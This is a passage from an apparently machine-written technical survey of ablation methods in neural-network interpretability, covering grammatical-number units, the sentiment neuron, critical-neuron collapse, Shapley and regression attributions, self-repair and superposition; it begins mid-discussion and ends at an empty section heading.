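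Meyes and colleagues interpret the gain in accuracy on 5s from removing unit 3 as a possible trade-off in training, in which the network lost some accuracy on 5s but recognized more of the other digits. The gain may instead occur because the network labels more images "5" without the unit. It would then get more of the real 5s right, even if it had become worse at telling them apart from other digits. Counting how many other digits it now mislabels as 5 would show which explanation is correct.

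### Units a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as an image's class, from a network's activations. Probes and ablation often pick out different units. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared the two methods in four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they sorted the units by selectivity and by average activation into 16 groups of equal size. They trained a probe on each group, then removed the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

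Probes did best with units that were strongly selective for or against the class. Ablation did the most damage when the units were both selective for the class and highly active. Removing the units most selective against the class had no effect on how well the network recognized it.

The difference probably comes from which images each test uses. A unit that is active for everything except juncos is useful to a probe because low activation indicates a junco. On pictures of juncos, its activation is already close to zero, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. Removing it could still matter on other images, where the unit may help rule out "junco".

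The most damaging group also differed by class. In one AlexNet layer, removing the most damaging group for "bookcase" pushed that class down almost 300 places, while no group pushed "junco" down more than 60. Because these results are for groups, they don't establish that any single unit was necessary. They do show that a unit can carry readable information about a class even when the network doesn't need that unit to recognize the class.

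### Two units that track grammatical number

The best early evidence for a specific unit in a language model comes from Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They tested whether it preferred the correct verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun "cars". Random guessing would be correct half the time.

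They zeroed each of the 1,300 units in turn. Only two of them, units 776 and 988, consistently brought the harder sentences down to around chance:

| Sentence | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
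| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |

A dash marks a loss of less than 10%. The other 1,298 units serve as a control for necessity, since removing any one of them did much less harm. The different sentence types serve as a control for specificity. Removing unit 776 hurt performance only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only on those with singular subjects. Neither removal affected simple sentences, which a general breakdown would also have harmed. The comparison doesn't rule out that these units have functions other than agreement.

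Lakretz and colleagues also found that each of the two units stores the subject's number when the subject appears, holds it while other nouns go by, and passes it on just before the verb. The rest of the network also carries number information, but only for the latest noun. A classifier trained to read the subject's number from the other units worked until the second noun, then began giving the opposite answer. This explains why the network can still handle short sentences after the ablation. When no other noun comes between subject and verb, the latest noun is the subject.

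On a mixed set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10%. A researcher who used only that test set could have missed unit 988, the singular unit, because averaging obscured its effect, much as overall accuracy concealed the bed unit.

To test whether the finding was specific to one trained network, a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), trained 19 more with the same settings. Each of the 20 networks had at least one unit whose removal significantly reduced accuracy on the harder sentences, with an effect more than 17 standard deviations from the average for removing a single unit.

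### The sentiment neuron

Another well-known unit was much less necessary than it first appeared. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Using that unit alone, they classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096. They concluded that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

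The conclusion doesn't follow, because other units could hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by deleting the unit and training a new classifier on the rest. They used four sets of reviews:

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
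| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The sentiment neuron summarizes sentiment very well, but a classifier can do without it. Deleting it lowered performance by at most 0.66 points. Of 1,000 classifiers trained on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, most outperformed the sentiment neuron.

Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the unit even hinders performance on SST. Their percentages fit the dataset's standard test set of 1,821 sentences, where the 0.11-point gain from deleting the unit amounts to two sentences. Deleting another unit gave a larger gain, to 92.15%, but this is only seven sentences and was the best result from trying every unit. Chance is enough to explain these gains, as it is with degrading dimensions in text embeddings.

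These tests refit the readout, so they don't measure how much the language model itself relies on the unit. Radford and colleagues did find that the unit influences what the model writes. When they held it at 1 during generation, the reviews came out positive, and at −1 they came out negative, although some of the negative ones still included favorable sentences. Zeroing the unit during generation and measuring the loss would test more directly whether the model needs it.

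### Three neurons and a total collapse

Recent studies have found much larger effects in large models. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed units from the top of the list until perplexity on a short text had risen at least tenfold.

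Removing three units was enough to make Qwen2.5-72B collapse, raising its perplexity on WikiText from 10.23 to 22,400. Gemma-7B also collapsed after losing three units, and it is the source of the increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude that the paper's abstract gives for a model the size of Qwen2.5-72B. Other models were less fragile. Qwen2.5-32B lost 45 units before it met the threshold, and its perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101.

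Removing the units one at a time would have missed them. Qin and colleagues tried every combination of the four critical units in two small Llama models:

| Units removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

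In the 1B model, removing the four dimensions one at a time raises the loss by a total of 0.09, while removing them all together raises it by 11.4. The set is therefore necessary, even though no single dimension in it is.

As a control, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 random units from three of the largest models, and perplexity rose only gradually. This shows that these models do not fail whenever a few units are missing, but it does not show what the critical units do.

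In the same three models, removing the critical units reduced the scores on seven benchmarks to exactly zero, including tests of science, mathematics and factual knowledge. One of these, GPQA, is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score of zero means that the models no longer produced answers the grading program could read. All seven zeros probably reflect the same failure, the loss of coherent text, and they give no reason to think that the units store scientific or mathematical knowledge.

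Massive activations are a likely cause of the collapse. Most of the critical units belong to the step that writes an MLP layer's result into the residual stream, as super weights do. Ranking units by the raw change in their activation also favors units with very large values. Qin and colleagues argue that the units aren't such outliers, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out rounding errors but not massive activations, which are just as large at higher precision. Replacing the units' activations with their means, as Sun and colleagues did with massive activations, would be a better test.

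*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) extended the work to two models that describe images. Removing four units made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse, and the four were the same for all ten kinds of object tested. Two were in an early layer of its language model and two were in a late layer. That language model derives from LLaMA2-7B, which has massive activations in exactly two dimensions, so the early pair may write those values and the late pair may remove them.

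The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing many more units, from about 1,000 for pictures of cars and tables to about 14,400 for trains. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a difference in robustness. But they ranked LLaVA's units by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient, which may explain part of the gap. If a few units have very large activations but small gradients, the second method would rank them far down the list.

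In their most informative result, removing 17–30% of the units in LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes the image, left the model's descriptions matching the pictures little better than random text would. Perplexity rose only by a factor of about one to four, so the model could still write fairly normal sentences. The damage is evidence about what the removed units do because one ability largely survived for comparison, which would not happen in a total collapse.

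### Unrelated tasks as a control

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used random units as a control for necessity and unrelated tasks as a control for specificity, across six tasks and five language models. It selected a set of important parts for each task, once from whole attention heads and MLP layers and once from single MLP neurons. For each task, it then used two scoring methods to calculate a specificity gap, which is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own set minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' sets.

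For whole heads and layers, the gap was only 0.7 points with one method and 5.4 with the other. Most of these sets passed the random control, so the models needed them, but removing another task's set did almost as much harm. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sets for all six tasks had 17 parts in common, 14 of which were MLP layers. With only the random control, researchers could have mistaken these general-purpose parts for a mechanism specific to addition or to multiple-choice questions.

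For sets of neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, which is strong evidence of specificity. The exception was the task with sentences like the one about John and Mary. Removing the neurons left accuracy on that task unchanged, so they failed the test of necessity and there was no effect whose specificity could be assessed.

Han and colleagues found a similar separation between broader kinds of task. The table breaks down their results by the domain from which they chose the neurons:

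| Domain of the removed neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The models' mistakes were consistent with the measured results. Removing the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the reasoning mostly correct, while removing the physical reasoning neurons led the models to write well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but none among the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that shared vocabulary alone produced the grouping.

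Han and colleagues chose neurons by comparing two versions of each problem that had different answers. This method tends to miss nearly constant values whose removal can make the whole model fail, whereas Qin and colleagues' noise ranking may favor them. This difference could explain why Han and colleagues found specialized neurons while Qin and colleagues found a collapse.

Both 2026 studies removed neurons in sets, and even 0.1% of a million neurons is 1,000, so their results are not evidence that any one neuron is specific to a task. The neurons that matter also change from one example to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected the top 10% of neurons on each example. Neurons that were selected in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of those selected on any one example, compared with 78–89% for whole heads and layers.

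## Redundant, interacting and compensating dimensions

In the small Llama models that Qin and colleagues tested, removing any one of the four critical dimensions barely changed the predictions, while removing all four severely degraded them. The same pattern can occur with just two units. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal 1 and that the output is the larger of them, $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$. Zeroing either unit leaves the other at 1, so $y$ stays at 1 and each unit has an ablation effect of 0. Zeroing both lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, a joint effect of 1.

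If the output is instead the product $h_1h_2$, zeroing either unit reduces it to 0. Each unit has an effect of 1, but the joint effect is also 1, not 2.

The interaction between two units is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

| Output | Effect of $h_1$ | Effect of $h_2$ | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 + h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $\max(h_1, h_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
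| $h_1h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction is positive for the maximum because either unit can compensate for losing the other, so the single effects understate what the pair contributes. It is negative for the product because the output needs both units, so adding the single effects counts the same loss twice. The same subtraction works for larger groups. Most of Mishra's groups of 100 neurons had positive interactions by this measure.

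Testing every pair can still miss something. If the output is the largest of three units that all equal 1, every single effect and every pair effect is 0, but removing all three has an effect of 1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the standard formula for the part of a joint effect that appears only when a whole set $T$ is removed:

$$I_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,A(R),$$

where $A(R)$ is the effect of removing the set $R$, and $|R|$ is the number of units in it. For the three units, $I_T$ is 1 and every pair interaction is 0. Qin and colleagues' published perplexities for Llama-3.2-1B imply a four-way interaction of between 10 and 11, which is most of the rise in loss from removing all four dimensions. Finding such sets by brute force is hopeless in a large model. One layer of 8,960 neurons has 40 million pairs and 120 billion sets of three.

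### Shapley values

Shapley values, which SHAP uses for parts of an input, offer a way to divide the output among interacting units. Here the score is the average change in output when a unit comes back, over every order in which the units could return to a network that starts with all of them removed. If $V(S)$ is the output when only the units in $S$ are intact and $N$ is the full set of $n$ units, the value of unit $i$ is

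$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

If the output is the maximum of the two units, whichever unit is restored first raises it from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 1/2. If the output is their product, it rises from 0 to 1 only when the second unit is restored. Each unit comes second in half of the orders, so each again has a value of 1/2.

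The values add up to the output in both cases, unlike the single effects. But the values are also the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the network could do without one of the units. Single ablation does, because it measures a unit's contribution when all the others are in place.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. The filters have too many subsets for an exact calculation, so they sampled random orders. In each order, they removed filters one by one from the intact network, replacing each filter's output with its mean. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they stopped and counted the contributions of the remaining filters as zero. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each of these shortcuts reduced the computation by a factor of about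 ten.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Accuracy fell to chance after the removal of about 30 filters chosen by Shapley value, or twice as many chosen by conductance. Filters were also ranked separately for four classes, such as zebras and police vans. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class lowered accuracy on that class more than removing those with the largest individual effects.

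The early stopping changes what the scores measure. If it saves nearly nine-tenths of the computation, most measurements come from networks missing at most about a tenth of their filters. This is probably sensible, since a network missing half its filters does nothing useful, but the scores are no longer strictly Shapley values.

Negative values can also identify filters worth removing. Ghorbani and Zou scored each filter in a network that classifies faces by gender, using its contribution to accuracy on a test set balanced by race and gender. Zeroing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. Choosing the filters by their scores on this test set may have inflated the gain.

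### Fitting a formula to many joint removals

Another approach is to look for the scores that best predict what happens when many components are missing. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. It resembles LIME, but it removes parts of the network instead of parts of the input:

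1. Remove a random 5% or 10% of the components, run the network on one input, and record the output.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random selections.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the components that remain.

If $C$ is the set of removed components and $f(C)$ the resulting output, the fit chooses a constant $b$ and one score $w_i$ per component to minimize

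$$\sum_{C}\Big(b + \sum_{i \notin C} w_i - f(C)\Big)^2.$$

Shah and colleagues measured the output as the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. For ResNet-50, they removed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters (1,136 filters) 100,000 times. They then tested how well each method's scores predicted the output after new random removals of the same size. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time. The single-filter scores were the best of the four alternatives to COAR, which included conductance.

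The test favors COAR, since it fits its scores to the same kind of removal. Even so, a correlation of 0.34 means that single effects account for only about 12% of the variation in these joint effects. COAR still did better with two to five times fewer runs, so extra computation doesn't explain the gap. With five times fewer, it used slightly fewer runs than removing every filter once would take. At a correlation of 0.65, more than half of the variation is still unexplained, probably in large part because of interactions that no sum of separate scores can capture.

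COAR's scores depend on how much of the network is missing during the fit. If each unit in the two-unit examples is missing 5% of the time, independently of the other, its fitted score is 0.05 for the maximum and 0.95 for the product. These are close to the effects of removing one unit alone, which are 0 and 1. If each unit is missing half the time, the scores in both examples are 0.5, the same as the Shapley values.

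Shah and colleagues zeroed weights, not activations. In a ResNet, batch normalization follows each filter and adds its own constant, so zeroing a filter's weights sets its channel to a fixed value that generally isn't zero. The scores were still accurate enough to guide targeted edits. Zeroing eight of ResNet-50's filters lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy.

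### The Hydra effect

With the maximum, $h_2$ has the same value whether or not $h_1$ is present. In a deep network, removing a dimension can also change later units in ways that offset its loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for Honus Wagner's sport, and measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the ablation effect. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the logit, with every other layer and the normalization divisor held fixed. The ablation effect also includes all the changes in later layers, and they measured it by replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

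For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer changed the logit less than the layer's direct effect on it. The opposite would be expected, since later layers also lose whatever they were using from the removed layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the logit. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was missing.

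In the middle layers, the two responses together compensated for about 70% of the lost logit. Their size closely followed the size of the loss. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the compensation.

Earlier researchers suggested that dropout teaches models to compensate for missing parts, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can compensate, though they did not test this.

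### Self-repair in single attention heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the ablation fails to remove. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

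They measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied greatly from token to token for the same head. On some tokens the logit rose after the ablation.

Some of the repair comes from the final LayerNorm and doesn't depend on later layers changing their outputs. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head directly contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the removal also makes the residual stream slightly shorter, the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which might enlarge everything by 2%. The logit is then 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

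In one head of Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean replacement and 100% with zeroing. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat the figure as rough. Before averaging, they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%, which would give even random noise centered on zero a positive average.

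Single neurons account for another part of the compensation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they studied.

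The neurons that contribute most to self-repair change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens where the last layer repaired the most. A neuron could therefore be very important to self-repair on a few texts and still have an ordinary average score.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the network was already making the adjustment called "repair" before the ablation, although the word suggests that a component switches on when another fails. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models, called the core neurons, carried 53–57%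 of the difference between the two answers.

Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the current statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Ahmad and colleagues place the replacement value $v$ on a scale they call the dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner. Suppose that a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The usual replacements then give these doses:

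| Replacement | Value written | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a balanced dataset | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Resample from a similar true statement | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Resample from a similar false statement | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Zeroing this neuron makes the true statement look more false than its false partner and exaggerates the signal on the partner, so it does far more than delete the signal. Resampling either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on the draw. Replacing the neuron's activation with the mean is neutral only on average. In the real data, it produced doses as large as 5.1 on pairs where the core neuron's two activations were close together.

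Ahmad and colleagues then set the core neurons to several doses and measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the correct verdict. These parts were single neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and combined directions that they computed from the weights. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

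Here "own" is the contribution when the core carries no true/false signal, and the slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the contribution depends on that signal. For one late neuron in Gemma, the fitted line is $-0.195 - 0.653\lambda$. This neuron lowers the margin of the correct answer by 0.85 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and by 0.20 when the core's signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$). The 0.65 rise in its contribution would count as compensation in an ordinary ablation study, even though the neuron still lowers the margin.

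Of the 81 later directions Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 depended on the core, with a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which they call counterweights, and positive in the other 16. To test how well a straight line describes this dependence, they fitted each line to three doses and predicted the results at two doses in between. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the relationship is smooth but only approximately straight.

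The results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these directions, since their contribution changes gradually with the dose. They also fit Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure neurons. But "opposition" doesn't describe every direction with a negative slope. One attention direction in Mistral behaves like a backup that is already partly active. Its contribution follows the line $0.302 - 0.083\lambda$, so it supports the correct verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 without the core's signal.

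The evidence for this account comes mainly from one task, with the answer read at a single token, although seven of ten later attention heads in GPT-2 small also followed the law on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to other directions may differ elsewhere. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits, yet zero and mean replacement can easily fall outside the tested range.

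They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate for LayerNorm, because deleting a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping in a partner's activation doesn't necessarily do so.

The law also does not cover a unit that has no influence in the intact model and becomes active only after a removal. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such units may exist.

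### Looking for backups after a removal

Suppose that $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$, and that a third unit, $h_3 = 1$, has no connection to the output. Units $h_2$ and $h_3$ both have an activation of 1, a gradient of zero and an ablation effect of zero. With $h_1$ removed, zeroing $h_2$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, while zeroing $h_3$ still has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, proves more generally that a score based only on this kind of information about each unit in the intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit.

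The paper's method therefore measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a primary set, and ranks candidates by how much the size of the effect grows. When both units equal 1, removing $h_1$ raises the effect of $h_2$ from 0 to 1 if the output is their maximum, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the output is their product. The method distinguishes these two cases, which Shapley values do not.

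In a well-studied example from GPT-2 small, three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Removing all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times the damage expected from their individual effects.

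With zeroing, this method scored 0.941 at finding the backups, against 0.603 for single removals. The best gradient-based score from the intact model was 0.665, and measuring effects only after the primary heads were removed scored 0.758. The gain depends on knowing which heads to remove first. When the researchers tried 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the average score fell to 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

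They checked that the selected heads carry the repair by removing the primary heads and holding the top eight candidates at their original outputs to stop them responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random heads. Freezing the divisors in normalization layers raised the detection score to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain why the backups are detectable.

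Results outside this example are weaker. In 12 further tests across four kinds of mechanism, the method's ranking had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the measured repair. In eight other models, the researchers studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. In all eight models, the heads the method selected accounted for more of the missing behavior than random heads did, but they accounted for more than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

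The method needs about two ablated runs per candidate instead of one, which is a modest increase in computation, but it has so far been used on attention heads. Using it on single neurons would require knowing which neurons to remove first.

### What a near-zero single effect rules out

If removing a dimension has close to zero effect on every input, not just on average, the network doesn't need that dimension's usual value to produce these outputs, as long as the rest of the network can respond to the change. The dimension could still be a spare copy, a backup, or a contributor whose loss later layers offset. For instance, dimension 26 of the GloVe vectors became dominant only after Li and colleagues deleted dimension 31 and retrained. Redundancy may also help text embeddings keep working after a random half of their dimensions is removed.

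Measuring the direct effect can separate some of these cases. If a neuron's output weights add a lot to the correct logit but ablating the neuron changes little, something downstream is offsetting the loss. An experimenter can confirm this by repeating the ablation with the later layers and normalization divisors frozen at their original values. If the direct effect is also close to zero, the neuron may be irrelevant, or it may act through later layers that have another source for the same information. Distinguishing these two possibilities requires removing several neurons together.

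A near-zero effect is still fairly good evidence that a dimension isn't one of the largest contributors. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance is very unevenly distributed and that repair is usually partial. If later layers offset 70% of a loss, a component with 100 times the typical direct effect would still show 30 times the typical direct effect. Removal is most likely to misjudge borderline components.

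Removing random groups of units together is a limited safeguard against overlooking redundant units. If each of 100,000 runs removes a random 5% of the units, a given pair is removed together in about 250 runs, which may be enough to notice that the two are interchangeable. A given set of four is removed together in fewer than one run on average, so this method would probably miss a set like the one Qin and colleagues found.

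## Features spread over many dimensions

Besides redundancy, the choice of axes used to describe the hidden vector can make a single dimension's effect small. Suppose that $h = (4, 0)$ and that the output is its dot product with the readout $(1, 0)$, which is 4. Zeroing the first coordinate lowers the output by 4, and zeroing the second doesn't change it. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, the hidden vector becomes about (2.83, 2.83) and the readout about (0.71, 0.71). The output is still 4, but zeroing either coordinate now lowers it by 2.

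Rotating by an angle $\theta$ gives effects of $4\cos^2\theta$ and $4\sin^2\theta$, so the first coordinate can have any score from 0 to 4 without any change in what the network computes. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, a rotation could spread the effect evenly, leaving each coordinate with only 0.02% of it. Judging by the scores, nothing in the vector would seem to matter much, even though one direction determined the whole output.

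### When the axes matter

The result of applying an activation function such as ReLU depends on the choice of axes. ReLU turns (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −3). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call the axes on which the function acts a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but they often don't. Zhou and colleagues' control with random directions suggests that some features in AlexNet do.

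The residual stream has no such step, so its axes should be arbitrary, yet trained models have massive activations in particular coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 residual stream dimensions sometimes took extreme values.

The extreme values remained when the researchers trained a model with a normalization layer that lacks LayerNorm's mean subtraction and separate scales, which were a possible cause because they depend on the axes. Rotating the stream of a trained model, along with all the weights connected to it, barely changed the loss, which is evidence against another possible cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

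They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models predicted text as well as the original, but their residual stream values no longer had unusually heavy tails. When all the layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their computations.

The main remaining possible cause was the training algorithm, Adam, which divides each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients. On its first step, Adam turns a gradient of (4, 1) into a step proportional to (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 3.54), and the step is again proportional to (1, 1), which becomes (1.41, 0) when rotated back. Plain gradient descent would take the same step with or without the rotation. The 2023 experiments didn't establish whether Adam was the cause, but a later LessWrong post,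 *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, makes the same comparison and concludes that it was.

A residual-stream coordinate can therefore be special in a trained model even though nothing in the architecture sets it apart from other directions. The score of dimension 2533 in LLaMA2-7B reflects something distinctive about that model, whereas an ordinary coordinate's score may depend mostly on the choice of axes.

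### Three features in two dimensions

Choosing better axes can't give every feature its own coordinate if there are more features than dimensions. Storing them anyway, in overlapping directions, is called superposition. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

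Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. To recover a feature, the model projects $h$ onto that feature's direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU.

Suppose that there are three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart and no bias:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If only feature 2 is active, with a strength of 1, then $h = (-0.5, 0.87)$. Projecting $h$ onto the three directions gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative values into zero. The model recovers the features perfectly. Zeroing a coordinate of $h$ changes the recovered values as follows:

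| Active feature | Intact | First coordinate zeroed | Second coordinate zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

When feature 2 is active, zeroing the second coordinate weakens feature 2 to 0.25 and makes feature 3 appear at 0.25, although feature 3 is absent from the input. This is a simple case of spoofing. If the three features are equally common and equally strong, replacing the coordinate with its mean gives the same result, because the features' directions cancel on average and the mean of each coordinate is already zero.

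An average score would hide most of these effects. If each feature is active alone a third of the time, the average squared error is 0.375 without the first coordinate and 0.417 without the second. The scores are similar, but removing the first coordinate erases feature 1, while removing the second leaves feature 1 intact and makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

Superposition makes recovery less accurate when several features are active at once. With features 1 and 2 both at 1, $h$ is (0.5, 0.87), and the model recovers each as only 0.5. Storing extra features is therefore worthwhile only if they are rarely active together. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features and two dimensions, it stored only the two most important features if all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At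 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A follow-up, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), used toy models with 1,000 features. Most features were either almost fully represented or almost absent, and more common features tended to be represented better. Changing weight decay, a training setting that usually shrinks weights, changed the degree of superposition.

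In a large vector, zeroing one coordinate changes each feature much less. If the features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, zeroing a coordinate typically weakens an active feature by about 0.02% and shifts the recovered values of the others by about as much, some up and some down. The coordinate's score therefore combines tiny changes to many features.

### Information that is encoded but not used

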